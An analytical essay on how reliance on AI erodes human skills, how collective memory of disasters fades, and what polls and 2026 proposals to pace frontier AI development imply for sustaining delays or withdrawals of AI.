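Lambiotte gives an example in which people reconsider their use of AI about once a week and skills adapt over about five weeks (*λ* = 0.2 per week). At that rate, an expert who relied on AI for five weeks would keep 37 percent of their skill, and a complete beginner who practised for five weeks would reach 63 percent of an expert's skill.

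When people reconsider, they look at one other person, chosen at random, and may copy that person's choice. If both do equally well, the chance of copying is one half. At the strength of imitation Lambiotte uses, it rises to 70 percent if the other person's work is worth 0.5 more. People see only how well others are doing and don't work out how well they would do after switching, so an AI user who copies a successful expert has to start with whatever skill they have left.

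The results depend on how fast skills change compared with how often people reconsider their choice. Lambiotte measures this with the ratio *ρ* = 2*λ*/*λ*<sub>R</sub>, where *λ*<sub>R</sub> is how often people reconsider. In the weekly illustration, *ρ* is 0.4. If *ρ* is small, people switch back and forth before their skills have time to change, but if it is large, they stick with a choice long enough to become experts or lose most of their skill.

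### Why returning is harder than adopting

In a population of experts, everyone's work is worth 1. Someone who tries AI produces work worth *b*, so AI spreads only if *b* is greater than 1.

In a population that has relied on AI for a long time, nobody has any skill left. A person who stops using AI, whom Lambiotte calls a holdout, produces almost nothing of value at first. Their skill grows with practice, but they keep meeting people who do better with AI, and they may give up before anyone has a reason to copy them. Anyone they persuade also starts with no skill. Unaided work spreads only if holdouts persuade more than one other person each, on average, before giving up. Lambiotte proves that this happens when the holdout's skill, averaged over the time they hold out, exceeds *b*.

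That average is easy to calculate if payoffs have almost no influence on whom people copy. A holdout then has a chance of about one half of giving up each time they reconsider, so they last two weeks on average. Their average skill over that time is

*ρ*/(1 + *ρ*) = 0.4/1.4 ≈ 0.29

If payoffs matter more, the least skilled holdouts give up first, which raises the average skill of the rest. The threshold for returning then rises to 0.32. Lambiotte checked this by simulating 10,000 AI users and 20 holdouts, all without skill. The holdouts' chance of bringing AI use below half fell to zero as *b* rose from 0.30 to 0.34.

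When *b* is between 0.32 and 1, a population can therefore stay in either state. Suppose *b* is 0.6 and everyone is an expert. A better model, or a period of low prices, raises *b* to 1.1 for long enough that everyone adopts AI and loses their skills. Then *b* falls back to 0.6. People could produce work worth 1 if they still had their skills, but someone who gives up AI now starts near 0, so everyone keeps using AI and produces work worth 0.6. They would return to unaided work only if *b* fell below 0.32.

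This threshold depends on how quickly people relearn a skill, not on how quickly they forgot it. A holdout who has lost the whole skill starts from zero whether the loss took months or years, and the outcome then depends on how much they can regain before giving up. Doubling the speed of learning raises the threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, while doubling the speed of forgetting leaves it unchanged.

The speed at which people forget skills affects how long a temporary advantage for AI must last to keep them working mostly with it afterward. In other simulations, Lambiotte raised *b* from 0.6 to 1.2 for a limited time and let people occasionally try the other way of working at random. The population always went back to working mostly without AI when the higher value lasted 15 weeks, but never when it lasted 17. When people forgot at a quarter of the speed, the higher value had to last about 37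 weeks to prevent that return.

### A switching cost that grows with use

Switching costs usually come from equipment or training that a customer would have to replace. In Lambiotte's model, AI costs nothing to adopt, and the cost of leaving it builds up in the user's own fading skill. The skill equations give these figures for an expert who starts using AI when *b* is 0.6:

| Weeks of relying on AI | Skill left | Immediate change in value of work from quitting | Weeks of practice needed to match AI |
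|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | +0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | +0.07 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.37 | −0.23 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.14 | −0.46 | 3.9 |
| 15 | 0.05 | −0.55 | 4.3 |

The difficulty of giving up AI rises quickly and then levels off, because there is little skill left to lose. On these assumptions, even someone who had lost all their skill could match the AI after less than five weeks of practice. People in the model stay dependent because they do not plan that far ahead. A real employer might accept a few weeks of poor work if it expected better work afterwards. But surgeons and programmers take years to train, and far fewer employers would wait if lost skills took a year to rebuild.

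### Evidence that people lose skills

The most cited study of skill loss at work comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. The centres used AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

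The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so this looks like the loss of an established skill. But the total number of colonoscopies at the centres also rose from 795 to 1,382, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from waiting lists. Tired or hurried doctors might have missed more growths. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which could also have affected the result. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways.

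The fall is also hard to interpret because the same doctors, when they used AI, found adenomas in 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, which was no better than before they had it. AI may have weakened their skills and only partly made up for the loss. Or something else, such as the heavier workload, may have lowered their detection rates both with and without AI.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. He suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. If doctors could correct such a habit in a few days, they would, in Lambiotte's terms, relearn very fast and could easily return to working without AI.

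A Norwegian trial tested what happens when doctors lose access to AI altogether. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured how often doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across:

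| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing AI than before they had it. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work got worse, so the effect may fade once AI is gone. That would make it easier to withdraw a system. But AI had not helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies after the removal, and all of them had gained experience since the study began, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

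A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors at one centre for three years and found no decline in their unaided work, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The research team included developers of the AI system.

Experiments outside medicine show effects within minutes. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems and then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, these participants solved 57 percent of the final problems, compared with 74 percent for those who never had the assistant. But the rules for excluding participants may have left weaker ones in the AI group. A second experiment, which tested everyone's ability beforehand, found a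 smaller gap, with 71 percent solved by the AI group and 77 percent by the others.

The people who had mostly asked the assistant for answers solved only 65 percent, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between them. A quarter of an hour is also too short for people to forget fractions, so the experiment is better evidence that people practise less and give up sooner than that they lose a skill they had already mastered. The same is true of the finding that Turkish students did worse after practising mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, and of an experiment with 52 novice software engineers, described in *Brainrot* (2026), in which those with AI understood code less well.

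Older technologies provide some evidence on whether people lose established skills. Lambiotte cites research linking habitual use of satellite navigation to weaker spatial memory, even among expert drivers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that automation in aviation has left manual skills largely intact but weakened people's ability to keep track of a situation, diagnose a fault and decide what to do next. These mental skills are closer than manual ones to the skills that people now hand over to AI.

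There is fairly good evidence that AI can stop people from learning, but only weak evidence that it makes experts worse. The model's return threshold depends on how fast people relearn, which these studies hardly measured. To measure it, researchers would have to take AI away from people who had depended on it for years and record how long they took to regain their skills.

### Skilled AI users, training and crowding

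The main model assumes that people's skill makes no difference to how well they work with AI. In practice, a good programmer may get more out of a coding assistant than a beginner, because they can tell when its code is wrong. In an appendix, Lambiotte lets AI-assisted work improve with the user's skill. The range of *b* in which people can get stuck then shrinks, and in one version its width falls from 0.24 to 0.05. AI that works best for experts is therefore easier to give up, although its users still lose skill in this version.

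The model also leaves out deliberate training. Lambiotte suggests that training people who return to unaided work would speed up relearning and so raise the return threshold. Airlines and hospitals could also make staff practise before they lose any skills. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* covers how doctors should maintain their competence with AI. Designers can help by making AI give hints instead of answers, as GPT Tutor did for the Turkish students. However, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that in experiments so far, such limits have not made people better than those who never had AI.

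*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar model but focuses more on what happens when everyone uses the same tools. An advertising slogan written with AI loses value if every competitor has a similar one. This effect, called crowding, gives people a reason to stop using AI as it spreads. Lambiotte also includes crowding, subtracting *cx* from *b*, where *x* is the share of people using AI and *c* is the strength of the effect. If *c* is 0.3, the return threshold rises from 0.32 to 0.62. In the earlier example, where *b* fell back to 0.6, people would then return to unaided work.

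Frigerio and colleagues therefore conclude that if developers make AI's output more varied, users benefit but also lose a reason to stop using it, which makes widespread adoption harder to reverse.

In both models, people are less easily stuck using AI when they keep to their choices for longer, because those who work without AI have time to become good at it. But this also divides the population into experts and people with almost no skill. Frigerio and colleagues estimate that *ρ* would be about 1 or more if people kept to their choices for months. Lambiotte's simpler formula would then put the return threshold at 0.5 or higher, so the example with a ratio of 0.4 may exaggerate the danger for workers who rarely switch tools.

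### Withdrawing AI and freezing it

A pause in developing more capable systems leaves *b* roughly where it is. People keep the AI they already use, so lost skills give them no new reason to object to the pause. They also keep losing skills during the pause, so withdrawing AI later becomes no easier. A pause helps most with tasks that experts still do better than AI. If it holds back the model that would have raised *b* above 1, the experts keep working without AI and keep their skills.

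Withdrawing a single model may not lower *b* much either, since people can usually switch to another, as users of GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5 could. Lost skills would matter most if a government withdrew every system that could do a particular job. None of the cases from 2019 to 2026 went that far. Even Italy's block on ChatGPT left programmers with GitHub Copilot.

A rule that bound everyone would also work differently from the return Lambiotte describes, in which people give up AI one at a time while others keep using it. If people obeyed the rule, nobody could go back to AI after a bad week, so everybody would relearn their skills. With *b* at 0.6 and skills that adapt over five weeks, a worker with no skill would match the AI in under five weeks and then overtake it. By the skill equations, the work lost before then would total a little over one week of an expert's output. If *b* were 1.1,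 however, people would never match the AI, even with their skills fully restored. They would still have good reason to want it back, so retraining would not remove the pressure to end the ban.

The model does not include voters, lobbyists or ministers, so it cannot show whether such a rule would last. But it suggests that a government might face its strongest opposition at the start, because workers would perform worst in the first weeks after a withdrawal and then improve with practice. Some employers could not accept even a short decline, such as a hospital whose doctors would miss tumours for five weeks while they relearned how to find them.

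It could instead retrain its doctors before AI is withdrawn, or have some of them keep working without it throughout. Lambiotte's simulations give some support to the second option. In populations with the same average skill and 70 percent of people using AI, everyone eventually returned to unaided work when most of the skill belonged to people working without AI, but everyone ended up relying on AI when most of it belonged to AI users. In this example, skill held by someone who still worked without AI had about three times as much influence on the outcome as the same skill held by an AI user, whose skill was already fading.

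## What collective memory research says about how long caution lasts

Lost skills could make AI harder to give up the longer people use it. Support for a delay may weaken over the same period if people forget the incident that persuaded them to accept it. They may stop thinking about the danger without deciding that it has passed, while still noticing the delay's drawbacks.

Research on collective memory, which is what a group remembers of past events and passes on, gives some idea of how quickly caution could fade. The studies cover songs, plane crashes and medieval floods, so they apply to AI only by analogy.

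### Memory in conversation and memory in institutions

The French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs introduced the idea of collective memory in 1925, arguing that people's memories depend on the groups they live in and talk to. *Communicative and Cultural Memory* (Assmann, 2008) divides collective memory into two kinds. Communicative memory is passed on through everyday conversation. No institution teaches or preserves it, and it reaches back about 80 years at most, the span of three generations who can talk to one another. Cultural memory is stored in texts, monuments, rituals and museums. It can last for thousands of years, but only if specialists such as priests, teachers or scholars keep passing it on.

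The 80 years are an upper limit. Assmann writes that memories last as long as the social bonds that support them, and some of those bonds are short. Suppose an AI laboratory has a serious accident and most of the engineers who saw it leave within five years. Their successors will know about it only if somebody has included it in a training course or a safety rule.

### How attention to songs, films and research fades

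Candia-Castro-Vallejos, Jara-Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in *The Universal Decay of Human Collective Memory*, looked for these two kinds of memory in data on what people pay attention to. They counted citations of physics papers and American patents over time. For songs, films and athletes, they compared the current popularity of old and new ones, using Spotify and Last.fm plays, YouTube trailer views and visits to Wikipedia biographies. Famous works attract attention because they are already famous, so they compared items that had been about equally successful.

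In their model, attention after *t* years is

*S*(*t*) = *N*/(*p* + *r* − *q*) × [(*p* − *q*)e<sup>−(*p*+*r*)*t*</sup> + *r*e<sup>−*qt*</sup>]

where

- *N* is the attention at the start, all of it from conversation
- *p* is the rate at which people stop talking about something and forget it
- *r* is the rate at which it passes from conversation into records
- *q* is the rate at which attention to the records fades.

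One of the paper's own illustrations sets *p* at 0.75, *r* at 0.10 and *q* at 0.05 per year. If attention starts at 100, the formula gives this curve:

| Years | From conversation | From records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 18.3 | 9.0 | 27.3 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 9.6 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Nearly three-quarters of the attention disappears in two years. The rest comes increasingly from records and fades by only about 5 percent a year. The amount that remains depends heavily on *r*. With *r* at 0.03, another value the paper uses, attention after ten years would be 2.5 instead of 7.6.

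This curve fitted the data better than two earlier formulas. The fast phase gave way to the slow one after roughly 5 to 10 years for songs, films and papers, and after 15 to 30 years for athletes. The evidence for songs, films and athletes is weaker than for papers and patents, because the researchers had data on their popularity from only one point in time. An old song may have few plays on Spotify because listeners have forgotten it, or because the people who loved it don't use Spotify.

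Forgetting may also be getting faster. Candia and Uzzi (2020), in *The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity*, found that physicists and inventors forgot earlier work more quickly as the number of new papers and patents grew. The most cited work lasted longer because more of the conversation about it passed into records, although both the conversation and attention to the records faded as fast as for other work. People who want a disaster remembered may therefore achieve more by getting it written into textbooks and rules than by trying to keep people talking about it.

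### The first weeks after a disaster

Attention to sudden events fades within days. Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, tracked daily visits to English Wikipedia pages for 300 days after earthquakes, plane crashes, mass murders, terrorist attacks and the deaths of well-known people. Their formula for visits *t* days after the peak is

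*S*(*t*) = *C*<sub>1</sub>e<sup>−*βt*</sup> + *C*<sub>2</sub>*t*<sup>−*α*</sup>

The first term describes readers with a passing interest, and the second describes readers with a lasting interest. *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> set the size of each group. *β* was typically about 0.4, so the first group shrank by about a third every day. *α* was about 0.3, so the second group halved between the 10th day and the 100th. The lasting readers became the larger group after 10 or 11 days, regardless of the type of event.

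*Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) reports a similar pattern in 2,362 series of mentions of people who had died. The burst of mentions fell below the lasting level after 14 days in the news and 18 days on Twitter.

These figures measure curiosity, which is different from caution. People stop reading about a plane crash once they know what happened, but that doesn't make them more willing to board an unsafe plane. Igarashi and colleagues also left out events whose pages never reached 1,000 visits in a day and events whose page visits peaked five or more days late. Some harms from AI come to light slowly, as the harm to some users of GPT-4o did, and attention to them may follow a different pattern.

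### New settlements after great floods

A study of Czech villages comes closer to measuring caution because it looks at what people did. In *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019) examined where people founded new settlements before and after seven extreme floods on the river Vltava, the first in 1118 and the last in 1845. They dated 1,293 towns and villages from archaeological finds and written records, and measured how high each stood above the nearest river or stream.

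The researchers then compared settlements from the 25 years before each flood with those from the two 25-year periods after it. In the first period after a flood, people founded settlements on higher ground. In the second, they again built about as close to the water as before the flood, and the researchers found no further change in the third and fourth. Existing villages did not move in this study, so it shows only where people chose to build new ones.

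Fanta and colleagues conclude that caution lasted about 25 years and depended on living witnesses. People had chronicles of the floods, but the chronicles did not seem to affect where they built. This fits Assmann's distinction, with the qualification that a written record offers little protection if nobody uses it to make decisions.

The 25-year figure is rough because the researchers worked in blocks of that length and could not tell exactly when builders lost their caution. They had meant to compare the flooded region with the rest of the Czech Republic, but settlements there also moved uphill after the floods, and by more. They think this is because many of the same floods hit other parts of Central Europe. If so, they had no unflooded region for comparison.

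A second test, covering 252 settlements in mapped valleys, was less clear. Across all seven floods, the share of new settlements inside flood zones did not differ significantly before and after. In the 17th to 19th centuries, around 10 to 15 percent of new settlements were in flood zones even after major floods.

People who returned to the river may have remembered the flood. The population was growing and safe land was running short, so they may have decided that having water every day was worth the risk of a disaster once in several generations. This matters for policy because reminding people of a danger does little if they have accepted the risk rather than forgotten it.

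### A model of forgetting and rebuilding

Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2013), in *Socio-hydrology*, had already built a mathematical model in which people forget a flood and move back. A flood shocks a town and raises its awareness of the risk, *M*. Between floods, awareness fades at a rate *μ*, and the town's centre moves towards or away from the river:

d*M*/d*t* = −*μM*

d*D*/d*t* = (*M* − *D*/*λ*) × *φ*/√*G*

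Here *D* is the distance from the river, *λ* is how far from it people want to live for a given level of awareness, *φ* is how fast they can build, and *G* is the size of the town. Large towns move more slowly because *G* is in the denominator.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *λ* is 5,000 metres and a flood raises awareness to 0.8. The town will start moving towards a distance of 4,000 metres from the river. If awareness fades at 5 percent a year, it will halve in about 14 years, and the target distance will fall to 2,000 metres. Building near the river will resume even though nobody has announced that the river is safe.

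In the model, only floods raise awareness. Di Baldassarre and colleagues support this assumption with interviews of 400 people in flood-prone areas. Ninety percent named past experience of flooding as the main reason they knew of the risk, and only 5 percent mentioned official information. If people respond to AI in the same way, an accident will build more support for a delay than warnings from developers will.

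Too much caution can hold back a town's growth. In this model, a town earns less the further it is from the river, and beyond a certain distance it shrinks. Viglione (2014) later modelled communities with longer and shorter memories, and found that those that stay afraid for too long give up growth they could safely have had.

### What an AI incident might change

An AI incident could similarly lead people to accept, for a short time, a delay they would otherwise resist. Later the danger would be only a memory, but a programmer who had lost a coding assistant would still miss it every working day, much as villagers needed water every day.

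If public attention to an AI incident fades as fast as attention to a plane crash, most of it will be gone before a parliament can act. The EU took about eight months to pass its amendments postponing parts of the AI Act, even though the main institutions agreed on a delay. An executive order or an export control can take effect the same day, as the one against Anthropic did in June 2026. Governments may therefore respond to incidents with whatever powers they already have. Candia and Uzzi, writing about the pandemic, suggested that policymakers could use the period of high attention to secure commitments that would last after attention fades.

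The analogy between floods and AI incidents has several weaknesses. Extreme floods on the Vltava were usually more than 50 years apart, whereas AI incidents can follow one another within months. Fanta and colleagues think people forget a danger unless something reminds them of it roughly once a generation, so frequent incidents might keep people cautious indefinitely. But each new incident might also draw attention away from earlier ones, as new papers seem to do in physics. AI also changes much faster than a river, so people may dismiss last year's accident because it involved an older model, even if the new one has the same fault.

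None of these researchers studied AI incidents, so neither the 11 days nor the 25 years should be used as a forecast. Researchers could apply Igarashi and colleagues' method to Wikipedia pages about AI accidents. A more useful study would survey the same people at intervals after an incident on whether they still supported a particular delay, since they might keep supporting it long after they stopped reading about the incident.

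People who want access can have long memories too, especially when something reminds them of losing it. In Wu's sample, posting about GPT-4o peaked around its retirement, six months after OpenAI first removed it.

### Memories of a missed technology

Some memories make people less willing to wait. European politicians often recall that mostly American companies came to dominate the internet. In a 2024 report for the European Commission, *The future of European competitiveness*, former European Central Bank president Mario Draghi wrote that Europe had largely missed the digital revolution led by the internet. He thought this explained much of the productivity gap between Europe and the United States, and he presented AI as a chance to catch up.

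Institutions strongly reinforce this memory. Statisticians publish new productivity figures every year, and economists and officials use them to explain what Europe lost. A successful safety delay leaves much less to remember, because the disaster it prevented never becomes an event that people can commemorate. Over time, people may therefore recall what was lost by moving too slowly more easily than the reason for caution.

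But the internet is a poor guide to how much a safety delay would hurt European firms. Draghi blamed restrictive regulation, a divided European market and too little finance for growing companies. These obstacles lasted for decades, whereas a staged release may keep a model from them for only a few weeks.

Politicians can still find the comparison persuasive. Along with delays in the technical standards, it may have helped companies win the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules. Speeches about the internet show what officials say they fear, but anyone who wants lighter rules for other reasons could also use them.

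### How institutions keep precautions in place

After Hurricane Betsy devastated New Orleans in 1965, Louisiana's governor, John McKeithen, vowed that nothing like it would happen in his state again. Hurricane Katrina struck 40 years later. CVPK, a Czech research centre, recounts this in its summary of an Economist article about the study of Czech floods. Congress also responded to Betsy by approving flood defences for the city in 1965, but they were still unfinished when Katrina struck.

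The Netherlands did more to make its precautions last. After the North Sea flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the country, parliament passed the Delta Act of 1958, which committed the state to a huge programme of dams and stronger dikes. Dutch law now sets safety standards for flood defences and requires regular inspections. The national water agency, Rijkswaterstaat, also closes the Maeslant storm barrier near Rotterdam every year as a test, though hardly anyone who works on it today can remember the 1953 flood.

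A law stays in force until somebody repeals it, even if people forget why it exists. An agency keeps staff and a budget for a danger after other people have stopped thinking about it. A drill lets people who never saw the disaster practice dealing with one. For AI, the equivalents might be a legal duty to test models before release, an inspectorate to enforce it, and a yearly exercise in which a developer has to shut down a model that customers are using.

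Institutions can also weaken the caution they are supposed to preserve. Di Baldassarre and colleagues describe the "levee effect", in which levees prevent small floods, so residents feel safe and build more near the river. A flood that overtops the levees then does far more damage. Safeguards that prevent minor AI accidents could likewise encourage hospitals or banks to depend more heavily on AI, which would make a rare failure worse.

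Passing a law also doesn't stop people who actively want to change it, as the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules showed. Rules may be harder to change once they are in force, partly because companies have by then paid to comply.

### Forgetting that opinion has changed

People also forget their own former opinions, which can help a new precaution survive. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US and campaigns for a pause in AI development, argued this in *Overton window shift amnesia* in June 2026, the day after the American government's order against Anthropic. The Overton window is the range of ideas a society considers acceptable at a given time.

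Elmore thinks people remember their position relative to others, such as being kinder or more progressive than average, rather than what they believed. When the average moves, they assume they always held the new view. Her main example is gay marriage. She recalls that almost none of the older people around her supported it in 2000, and says many such people now sincerely believe they were always sympathetic. This forgetting makes the change more secure, because few people remember an earlier position they might want to return to.

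It can also discourage campaigners, who forget how much resistance they have already overcome. Elmore writes that when she began organising about three years earlier, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her that a pause was almost impossible and that talk of human extinction was too strange for a mass movement. By June 2026 Mitt Romney, a former presidential candidate, had called the risk of extinction from AI "our highest and most urgent national priority". Elmore also counts the order against Anthropic as a partial pause.

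Her evidence is mostly personal recollection, and she has a reason to emphasise signs of progress. The order was also a weak example of a pause because it did not stop Anthropic from training other models. Polls taken at different times are a better test of whether opinion has changed than anyone's memory.

If Elmore is right about how people forget, the process could also work against a pause. People who have used powerful AI for several years without restrictions may come to believe they were always comfortable with it, even if they once wanted developers to stop.

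## Public support for slowing AI and the pacing proposals of 2026

By early 2026 more Americans were using AI chatbots, but most thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 adults by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation. In it, 49 percent said they used AI chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024. Sixty-three percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent thought the pace was about right and 2 percent thought it was too slow. The rest were unsure.

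The shares of adults who use chatbots and who think AI is advancing too quickly add up to 112 percent, so at least 12 percent of adults, or about a quarter of chatbot users, belong to both groups. The true share is almost certainly higher, because this minimum assumes that every non-user thinks AI is moving too fast. At most about 4 percent of chatbot users think AI is moving too slowly, and that figure assumes everyone with that view uses chatbots.

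Age differences also hint that using AI does not make people enthusiastic about it. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, but 48 percent of those under 30 expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37 percent of those aged 50 or more.

This is the strongest evidence against the claim that adoption pressure makes delays impossible to sustain. People can rely on today's chatbots without wanting more powerful ones soon. Demand for existing products may therefore make it hard to keep them off the market but still allow a pause on more powerful ones.

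### Polls on particular delays

People who think AI is moving too fast don't necessarily support a specific delay. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The following month, Jamie Elsey and David Moss of the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults and estimated that 51 percent of the public would support a pause on some AI research and 25 percent would oppose it. Support had been 58 to 61 percent in YouGov polls that spring, so the result depended somewhat on the wording.

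The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64 percent opposed developing superhuman AI, either at all or until it was proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for this position, and its question made agreement easy, since few people would say they want uncontrollable AI.

Neither survey included a question about giving up something respondents already had. Support for other policies often falls when people would have to pay for them. In a 2018 survey by the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute and the AP-NORC Center, 57 percent of Americans said they would pay an extra $1 a month on their electricity bill to fight climate change, but only 23 percent would pay $40. In a comparable AI survey, researchers would ask chatbot users whether they would still support a delay if it meant losing their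 favourite model, or working for a year with a tool that competitors abroad had already replaced.

The polls are therefore better evidence of support for a pause than for a withdrawal, because users would notice losing access on the first day.

People may also want AI to slow down but distrust whoever would slow it. Gottfried and colleagues report that 67 percent of Americans have little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. About six in ten lack confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

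An international pause would also need support in countries where people worry less. *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026), a commentary from the Tony Blair Institute, reports that 45 percent of British adults see AI as a risk to their society and only 16 percent as an opportunity, while 76 percent of people in India, 79 percent in Nigeria and 68 percent in China trust AI. Governments in those three countries may feel less public pressure to join a pause.

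### AI in the November midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Before the vote, Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that AI's leaders were becoming a "monumental political liability". An expert quoted by Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thought voters had sent a message that they were "unhappy about AI".

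One expert's interpretation is weak evidence of how much AI affected the result. Some voters who disliked AI may have cared more about prices or President Trump.

The change of control may still matter for AI policy. Stanton reports that legislation had largely stalled while Republicans, following Trump, took little action. Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill to address public anxiety about AI, and they could push one through Congress, though the White House might not welcome it.

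Such a bill need not delay the release of any model. The Tony Blair Institute's commentary lists public worries about energy costs and online safety as well as jobs. A parent worried about chatbots may want age checks, and a family with a high electricity bill may want data centres to pay more for power. The commentary also describes a growing number of local restrictions on data centres in the United States and a proposal in Congress for a national moratorium on new ones. A moratorium could slow AI by limiting computing power, without taking away the chatbots people already use. People living near a proposed data centre also have a personal reason to support a moratorium.

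The institute, which receives funding from Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison's foundation, opposes these moratoriums as blunt measures that would leave countries behind. It compares them to the reaction against nuclear power after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and says that reaction contributed to decades of stagnation. If so, public caution can last much longer than attention to a plane crash. But nuclear plants are also expensive and slow to build, so fear was only one reason for the stagnation.

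### What AI employees asked for in July

Some of the people building AI also want a way to slow it down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' July statement, had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and it gained more later. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

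The statement warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, after which their systems could improve faster than people's ability to understand or control them. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". These tools would let society slow development if it needed more time, but the statement did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

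The signatories wanted a collective arrangement because each company and country was under strong pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The signatories were in a position like the parents who would buy AI for their own child but ban it for everyone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, hoped laboratories would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

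### Amodei's speed limit

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Altman agreed within hours, and the heads of other developers supported the idea. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) note that the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House later that month, but that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after the essay.

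On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed an outline for legislation. He still considers it infeasible and undesirable to stop or pause AI development, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits and he believes companies can build it safely. His plan has five parts, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarises:

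- Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories, with access similar to that of employees.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
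- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The wait in the fourth part would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better systems, which then build even better ones. Amodei thinks AI could soon do this without human help.

Anthropic has begun with a shorter wait of 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes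 the difference between 14 and 60 days to competition and investor pressure. Parekh adds that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments, so Anthropic could drop them if they became too burdensome.

### Why customers would hardly notice the wait

The speed limit restricts what a laboratory's own researchers may do with a new model. Customers could still buy that model as soon as the company released it, and nobody would lose an older one. Users' attachment to an older model led OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, but it would give them no reason to object to the speed limit. Fear of falling behind would not give them one either, because making Anthropic's researchers wait does not put a programmer in Ohio at a disadvantage to one in Texas.

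Customers would lose out indirectly, because future models would reach them later. But customers would not know how good those models might have been or when they would have come. The companies and their investors would know, so most of the resistance would probably come from them.

The rule's low visibility is also a weakness. Millions of people notice when a chatbot disappears, but outsiders can't see whether a laboratory is using a forbidden model to design experiments, so public support can't help enforce the rule. Amodei's fourth proposal therefore can't work without the evaluators in his third.

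A rule that barely inconveniences people may also do little to slow AI. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delays it by 37 days.

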